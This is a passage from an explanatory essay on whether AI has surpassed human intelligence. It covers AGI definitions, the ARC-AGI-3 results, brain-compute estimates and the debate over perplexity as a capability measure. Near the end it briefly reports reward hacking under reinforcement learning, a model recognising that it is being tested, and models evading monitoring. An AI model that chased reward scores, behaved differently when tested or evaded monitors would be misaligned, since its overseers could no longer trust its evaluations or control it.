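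Google DeepMind's later work replaces the single level with a profile of separate scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the AI, under the same conditions. The AI would then get a percentile for each faculty. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though no practical sample includes the full range of human talent.

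The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems because researchers still lack good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The authors propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and acknowledge that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they scored real models against this definition. They took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most major human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

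| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, which means neither could keep learning from its own recent experience. Developers work around this by giving a model very long texts to read at the start of each job, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient, and unworkable for tasks that build on weeks of experience. They recommend publishing a model's score in each area, because a model with a total of 90 points might still have no lasting memory. They admit that weighting the areas equally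 is a choice, and the tests leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. Most graduates could not get full marks, because few people are proficient in all ten areas.

The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so nothing AI did in mathematics in 2026 could raise the score.

### What AI could and could not do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and it limits how much the number of primes can differ from a known estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check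 every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

It followed six months of similar results. In May an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In September, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported, another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

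A person working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis after mathematicians had failed to do so for 167 years, so on this one problem the pair surpassed the combined efforts of humanity. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which a member of staff told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model did not find a proof, but it improved a long-standing result on how many of the zeros obey the hypothesis.

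Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the proof is correct, Masullo will have done alone what Alpöge did with Claude.

Better evidence for AI working alone comes from computer science. In October Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central method with no human input. AI has therefore surpassed the best experts on particular problems in parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science, sometimes without help. This falls short of Hassabis's threshold, because he also wants a machine to come up with important conjectures, and people posed all of these problems. Williams adds that the ability may not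 extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with a task like planning a wedding.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on more ordinary work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its launch announcement, about twice that of GPT-6 Astra.

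That is a very fast rise, but the professional still did better work on nearly three projects in five. The professionals in this comparison are competent freelancers, who are more skilled at these jobs than the average adult but are not the best in the world. Most adults could not have done the jobs to a professional standard, so Fable 5.2 very likely beats the average person at them. It does not meet the threshold in OpenAI's charter. Even a score above 50% would not show that it did, because the index counts ties as successes while the charter requires AI to outperform people, and because freelance computer work is only a small part of the economy. Fable 5.2 also falls well short of Amodei's requirement that AI beat the most capable people at everything they can do remotely.

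Most definitions of AGI exclude physical work, where AI's record is mixed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But in November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Most human drivers would have understood what the police wanted. Driving is also only one kind of physical work, and general-purpose robots are probably further behind.

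| Reading of "surpass" | Had AI done it by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Better than the average adult at some tasks | Yes, decades ago |
| Better than the average adult at most mental tasks | Probably for short tasks on a computer; doubtful where the work needs lasting memory |
| As good as a paid professional at most freelance projects | No, but at about two in five |
| Better than the best experts at some tasks | Yes, including some famous problems in mathematics |
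| Better than the best experts in most fields | No |
| Better than all humans together at virtually everything | No |
| Faster than people, and in more copies | Yes, for reading, writing and programming |
| Better than people at physical work | Safer driving in some cities; not in general |
| Better than people who use AI | Not in general |

The last row is the hardest to test. A freelancer with access to Fable 5.2 can hand in whichever is better, their own work or the model's, so if they can tell which is better, the quality should be at least as high as the model's. People lose that advantage once they can no longer judge the work or find anything to add to it. Alpöge could still add something in November 2026, since he knew where Claude should look.

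## Whether intelligence is one quantity on which people and machines can be ranked

The best evidence for a single scale of intelligence comes from testing people. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single quantity (general intelligence, or g) explained the pattern.

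### The general factor in people and in AI models

Psychologists have replicated Spearman's finding many times. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 means the scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Researchers use factor analysis to calculate how much of the variation in scores a single underlying quantity would explain. In people, this "general factor" explains 40% to 50% of the variation.

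The general factor is useful for ranking people because the choice of tests hardly affects it. Krakauer points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. The factor also predicts education, job performance and health.

However, the correlation doesn't show that one thing in the brain makes people intelligent. Each test may draw on many small abilities, and if any two tests share some of them, the scores will correlate even if no single ability is used in every test. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from its supposed cause, which psychologists still dispute. The cause makes little difference when a school or an employer ranks people, but without knowing it, nobody can assume that the same pattern exists in machines, which are built differently.

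In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) compares the general factor of intelligence to physical fitness. He argues that if people took a wide range of athletic tests, all the results would correlate and a general factor of fitness would emerge. That factor still wouldn't predict how people would cope on the surface of Venus. A car is much faster than a runner but can't climb a ladder, and the fitness factor can't be used to decide which is fitter because it only describes how human bodies differ from one another.

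AI models also have a general factor. Ilić and Gignac found that it explained about 66% of the variation in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Krakauer found 90% in a much smaller sample of 19 models and five benchmarks. Both figures are higher than the human one, but some of the reasons have little to do with intelligence. Companies build each model to improve on the last, so later models score higher on everything. They also train their models on much of the same text and work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. The figure was also lower among models released between April and September 2024 (77%) than among those of the previous year (92%). He attributes this to companies starting to specialise, although he had only seven models from each period.

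A general factor exists in models, but it ranks them only against each other. It does not measure how capable they are overall, since a group of very weak models could have one too. To put people and models on the same scale, researchers would have to show that the tests measure the same abilities in both.

### A scale for any agent at all

Three years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg tried to define intelligence without basing the definition on people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards.

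One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change strategy. Legg and Hutter think that nearly any game, puzzle or test can be described in this way. Their measure combines an agent's results in all of them:

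Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment. It can be any environment that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
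- Σ (sigma) means that the products of weight and reward are added up over all the environments.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because nobody can take a simple average of results from infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one to try first. They argue that intelligence tests already reward people for applying this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

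If the measure worked, it would put every person, animal and machine on one scale. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K is always relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that fixes the language. A game that takes a long program on one machine may take a very short one on another that has most of the game built in.

A small example shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose that agents A and B do equally well everywhere except in a maze game and a card game. A expects a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 at cards, while B expects 0.3 in the maze and 0.8 at cards. On one reference machine the maze takes a program of 2 bits and the card game one of 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On another machine the lengths are the other way round. (Real programs would be much longer.)

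| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of cards | Agent A | Agent B | More intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 2 bits, cards 5 bits | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.231 | 0.100 | A |
| Maze 5 bits, cards 2 bits | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.078 | 0.209 | B |

Neither agent has changed. For the first machine, A's total is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32, and the other totals come from the same calculation.

Hutter later helped to show how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing at all, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. They chose a machine on which one environment has an extremely short program and therefore almost all the weight. In that environment, any departure from the chosen behaviour leads to zero reward for ever. They used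 a similar method to give a score near zero to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

A defender can object that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one to use instead. Researchers could require a machine that some standard machine can imitate with a short program, but they would still have to choose the standard machine. A difference of only ten bits in program length also changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

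The measure is also hard to turn into a practical test, because a computer can approach the true score but never finish calculating it, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting does seem odd for comparing AI with people, because a hospital or a law firm would take an enormously long program to simulate and so would count for almost nothing next to a coin game.

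### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet thinks it is a mistake to seek one scale of intelligence for all possible agents. In his view, human intelligence is specialised, like the human body. For example, people navigate two-dimensional spaces easily, three-dimensional ones less easily, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. He thinks a test only makes sense for a stated range of tasks, and he recommends the range that matters to people. He sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't outperform people within that range or cover a wider one.

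Chollet also distinguishes intelligence from skill. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. If two players begin with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for an hour, the one who plays better at the end is more intelligent by this definition.

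His ARC-AGI tests put this into practice. They assume only the basic knowledge that psychologists believe people are born with, such as that objects persist when they move and that small numbers can be added. The first two versions are visual puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few examples of a pattern of coloured squares being transformed and has to work out the rule. The third, launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many moves a player needs to solve a game the first time they see it, compared with the number people need (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People could solve every game, and the best AI models scored below 1%.

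Six months later, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public had played the games, and that the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines even after AI could solve the games.

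This result depends on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model keeps between moves only the notes it chooses to write down. In the other set-up, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest scores, which ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Company's own set-up |
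|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did three times as well once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The complaint seems fair, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and don't have to rely on notes. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up too.

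The ranking also depends on which resource one counts. GPT-6 Astra uses fewer moves than the median person but costs far more. One run through the games at its highest setting cost $17,332, for which ARC Prize could have paid people for nearly a thousand attempts at a game, including bonuses. Neither count includes the experience a model gains before the test by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet's definition of intelligence would include that experience, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only what happens during the game.

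Scores on the older puzzles raise a similar doubt. In 2026 the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Even a tiny model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics chips for twelve hours. The entry combined many separate improvements to the model, its training and the software around it, and Frieder found that none was decisive alone. The people who made these improvements knew what kind of puzzle to expect, so by Chollet's reasoning some of the intelligence in the result is theirs.

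*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, is more sympathetic. It accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people mean by the word. ARC Prize makes only a limited claim for its test and doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

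### The objection that there are many abilities and no common order

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped to found the magazine *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to assume that success at one narrow task moves a machine along a continuum towards general intelligence.

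Krakauer, who works at the same institute as Mitchell, argues that researchers should map the different dimensions of intelligence instead of looking for a single factor. In his data on models, most of the correlations between benchmarks that remained after he subtracted the general factor from the scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

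The average correlation is weak evidence for that, because subtracting the general factor itself produces negative correlations. In Krakauer's data, the general factor is very close to a model's average score across the five benchmarks. Once that average is subtracted, a model that scores above it on one benchmark has to score below it on another. With five benchmarks that count about equally, this alone would give an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer sees a second general dimension in models released from September 2024 onwards, but the evidence comes from only four models, and he says he can't confirm it.

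Even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could still surpass people. If it scores higher than a person on every ability, its weighted total will also be higher, whatever positive weight each ability is given. People who disagree about whether mathematics matters more than tact would still agree on whether the machine or the person is ahead. They wouldn't need a common unit for mathematics and tact, because they would only need to know which is better at each.

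The reply only works if "every ability" refers to a limited list. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be at least as good as another in every environment a computer could simulate and better in some. If two agents behave differently, one can define an environment that rewards one agent for ever and punishes the other for ever from the first point where their actions differ. People therefore cannot be better than squirrels in every such environment. The list has to be limited to abilities that people care about, such as the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues want to test. A longer and more detailed list makes it harder for a machine to be ahead on everything.

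No current AI system is ahead of people on every ability in a reasonable list. Models are much stronger in mathematics than in lasting memory, for example, so whether they rank above people overall depends on how much weight each ability gets. As models improve, fewer weightings will put people first. Once a machine is ahead on nearly every ability, people can rank higher only if almost all the weight goes to the few exceptions. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in "virtually all domains", therefore makes sense without a single scale of intelligence.

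But a machine's lead over people on every ability would show only that it ranks higher, not by how much. Wang's "1000x smarter" has no meaning without a unit, and the limit that Altman and Brockman propose needs one too.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person

A list of abilities is of little use without tests that measure them. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what Matters* that a model that does well on an intelligence benchmark is in some sense intelligent if the benchmark has high construct validity, but that the score may be irrelevant or misleading if it does not.

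An exam can be valid for people but not for a language model. A medical student who passes the written final can probably also examine a patient, because students learn both in the same years and the weaker ones tend to struggle with both. Students also can't memorise every question ever set. A model's training data may include thousands of past papers with answers, but the model has never examined a patient. Its score could be higher than the student's and still be a much weaker predictor of how it would do on a ward.

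Bean and colleagues had experts review 445 articles on benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They warn that weak links between a test's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported claims and misguided policy. They also published a checklist for benchmark designers.

Researchers can check validity partly by comparing scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard conditions. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should do well on the rest, and scores on these benchmarks should correlate more closely with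 each other than with scores on a reading test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same approach to 56 benchmarks.

The second condition is hard for language models to meet, because their scores on nearly everything rise together. Their abilities also seem to divide up differently from human abilities. Ilić and Gignac chose their 12 tests to represent four abilities from the standard theory of human intelligence, but in the models' scores, specialist knowledge merged with reading and writing. In Krakauer's data, after the general factor was removed, school-level arithmetic problems grouped with programming, while competition mathematics grouped with advanced science questions. His sample was small, but if the pattern holds, a model's score for mathematics does not describe a single ability in the way that a school grade does.

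Researchers can test a model on actual work instead of relying on exams. Employers use exams for people largely because they can't try out every applicant for a year, but a company can run a model on hundreds of real jobs in a short time. The results may be very different from exam scores. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat the professional on only about one in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though it learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person and knows far more facts than anyone. Most people would expect a job applicant with both of those qualities to do very well.

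## Measuring intelligence by computing power and by text prediction

Some researchers compare machines with people, or with each other, without first choosing a list of abilities to test. The older method is to count the operations a computer performs each second and estimate how many a brain performs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, prefers to measure how well a language model predicts text. Either method gives a single number, but it is hard to tell from that number how intelligent a machine is, and harder still whether it is more intelligent than a person.

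### Computers and brains

In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because programs could already do similar work, such as detecting edges and movement, and he judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match it. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he estimated 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second. His result, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure.

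For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. Like Moravec, he scaled up from parts of the brain whose work a program can do. He also estimated what it would take to imitate the brain's known mechanisms, how much computation the laws of physics would allow on the brain's energy supply, and how much information brain cells pass to one another. The estimate from mechanisms alone ranged from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. In Open Philanthropy's published summary, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. He gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21, a million times as many.

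By Carlsmith's middle figure, the hardware has been available for years. One Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs around 10^15 operations per second at the low precision that neural networks use. But equal speed does not mean equal ability, because the number of operations does not measure what they achieve. A neural network performs the same number of operations per word before training, when it produces gibberish, as it does afterward. Carlsmith estimated only the hardware a machine would need. He assumed it would have the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

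One could instead count the operations that go into learning. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in its first 32 years. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Training some of these models may therefore have taken up to 100 times as many operations as a young adult's brain has performed, although this comparison leaves out what evolution contributed to the brain.

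McCandlish's disclosure also shows that the number of training operations is a poor way to compare models. California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold in their laws on the most advanced AI, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have improved so fast that a model's pretraining loss is now a much better guide to its ability than the number of operations used to train it.

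### What loss and perplexity measure

Pretraining loss and perplexity are two ways of expressing the same score. To score a model, researchers take text it has never seen and look up the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. They then calculate:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(t)

perplexity = e^L

- T is the number of tokens in the text.
- p(t) is the probability that the model gave to the actual token at position t, after reading everything before it.
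- ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty for each token, −ln p(t), is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.
- Σ means that the penalties are added up over the whole text.
- L, the average penalty, is the pretraining loss. Its other names are cross-entropy and log-perplexity.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05, the penalties are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. The loss is their average, about 2.0, and the perplexity is about 7.4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens.

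A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, shows that a token with probability p takes at least −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Arithmetic coding gets very close to this minimum. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as that token's probability. The sender then keeps the slice for the actual token, divides it in the same way for the following token, and repeats this to the end of the text.

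In the chocolate example, the last slice has a width of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.0025, so a binary number of about nine or ten digits can identify it. Ordinary computer text uses 176 bits for the same three words and the spaces before them. The receiver runs the same model and retraces the steps to recover the text. Because pretraining reduces the average penalty, it trains the model to compress text.

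Compressing text can require something like thought. A model can give a high probability to the right number after "17 × 23 =" only if it has memorised the answer or can work it out. But good compression alone does not make a program intelligent in the usual sense. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a model with 163 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern chatbot, that compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 million. In September 2026 it took second place on a text compression benchmark that is more than 20 years old. The compressed size includes the decoder and its stored numbers, so a large model could not compete even if it predicted the text far better.

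### Pachocki's case for perplexity

Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He therefore thinks that anyone who wants to understand AI's progress should track how good the compressors are. He published OpenAI's figures on 22 November, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

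Pachocki's main complaint about ordinary benchmarks is that they saturate quickly. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that he finds perplexity has remained "informative" and proposes it as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Developers can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so it might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Companies could base their common limits on it.

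overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

The figures must be logarithms, because perplexity can never be below 1. Raschka reads them as averages of natural logarithms per token, the usual convention in machine learning. The table converts them on that basis and adds the figure for an unreleased OpenAI model, which 机器之心 also reported. The last column shows the probability that a model would have to assign to every actual token to get the same score.

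| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 1.06 | 48% |
| Where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 50% to 51% |

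If OpenAI had used logarithms to base 2, the first three perplexities would be 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69, and the order of the models would be the same. With either base, the model at 0.76 would compress the test text into a file 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 would, if both split the text into the same tokens.

An increase from 40% to 47% seems very small for the difference between GPT-4 and a model that can do original mathematics. This may be partly because most tokens are easy to predict or depend on trivial matters such as formatting. Suppose that only one token in a thousand requires difficult reasoning, and that a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its average loss then falls by only 0.0045. A model could achieve the same reduction by getting slightly better at predicting how programmers lay out their code.

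Nobody can infer a model's abilities from its loss without having seen what other models did at similar values. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss value. Pachocki matched abilities to values after the models existed, and he extrapolated his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 from a few such matches.

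*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares log-loss to reaction time, which is related to intelligence in people, but not linearly. The comparison also suggests a problem with ranking different kinds of things on one such measure, because a simple electronic switch reacts faster than any person and nobody thinks it is more intelligent.

Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in written steps (chain-of-thought reasoning) makes models much better at hard problems but does not lower their perplexity. OpenAI also admits that it has little unseen text for the measurements. Pachocki wants companies to use other measurements alongside loss, and he has not proposed a specific limit.

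### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he didn't think it was good enough to base a limit on, mainly because it doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning.

He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, such an index combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. A statistical method finds the values that best fit all the known results. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if the models were tested on different benchmarks.

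| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

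Pachocki regards everything after pretraining as a way of harnessing intelligence that the model already has. He could therefore answer that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than o3 and that OpenAI had done less to make use of its intelligence. This view is coherent, but it separates intelligence from what a model can do. When company leaders predict that AI will surpass people, they usually mean that it will do things better than people can, and for that claim o3's higher score matters more than GPT-4.5's lower loss.

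Anthropic's models from 2026 are better evidence for Pachocki's view. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and the company's strongest internal model in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven models from this period. The model with the lower loss scores worse on the index in only one of the 21 possible pairs. However, the newer models also had other improvements, so this agreement doesn't prove that lower loss made them more capable.

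Kaplan also argued that developers could deliberately make a model's loss look worse by changing how training ends, adding other training goals or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of this need make the finished product worse, and customers don't pay for low loss. But to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would have a probability of zero and therefore an infinite penalty, so the model's perplexity would be infinite however capable it was.

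Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, less than half that of OpenAI's best model in November 2026, although Claude 1 is far weaker. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Using a common test text and correcting for different tokens would remove much of this difficulty, but companies could still manipulate the result.

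Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. He fears that a limit on loss would lead companies to put smaller pretrained models through much more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, the larger models of one generation did better than the smaller ones, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2 (lower is better). He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He accepts that OpenAI has good reason for the opposite worry, since models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates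 of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Doubts about OpenAI's curve

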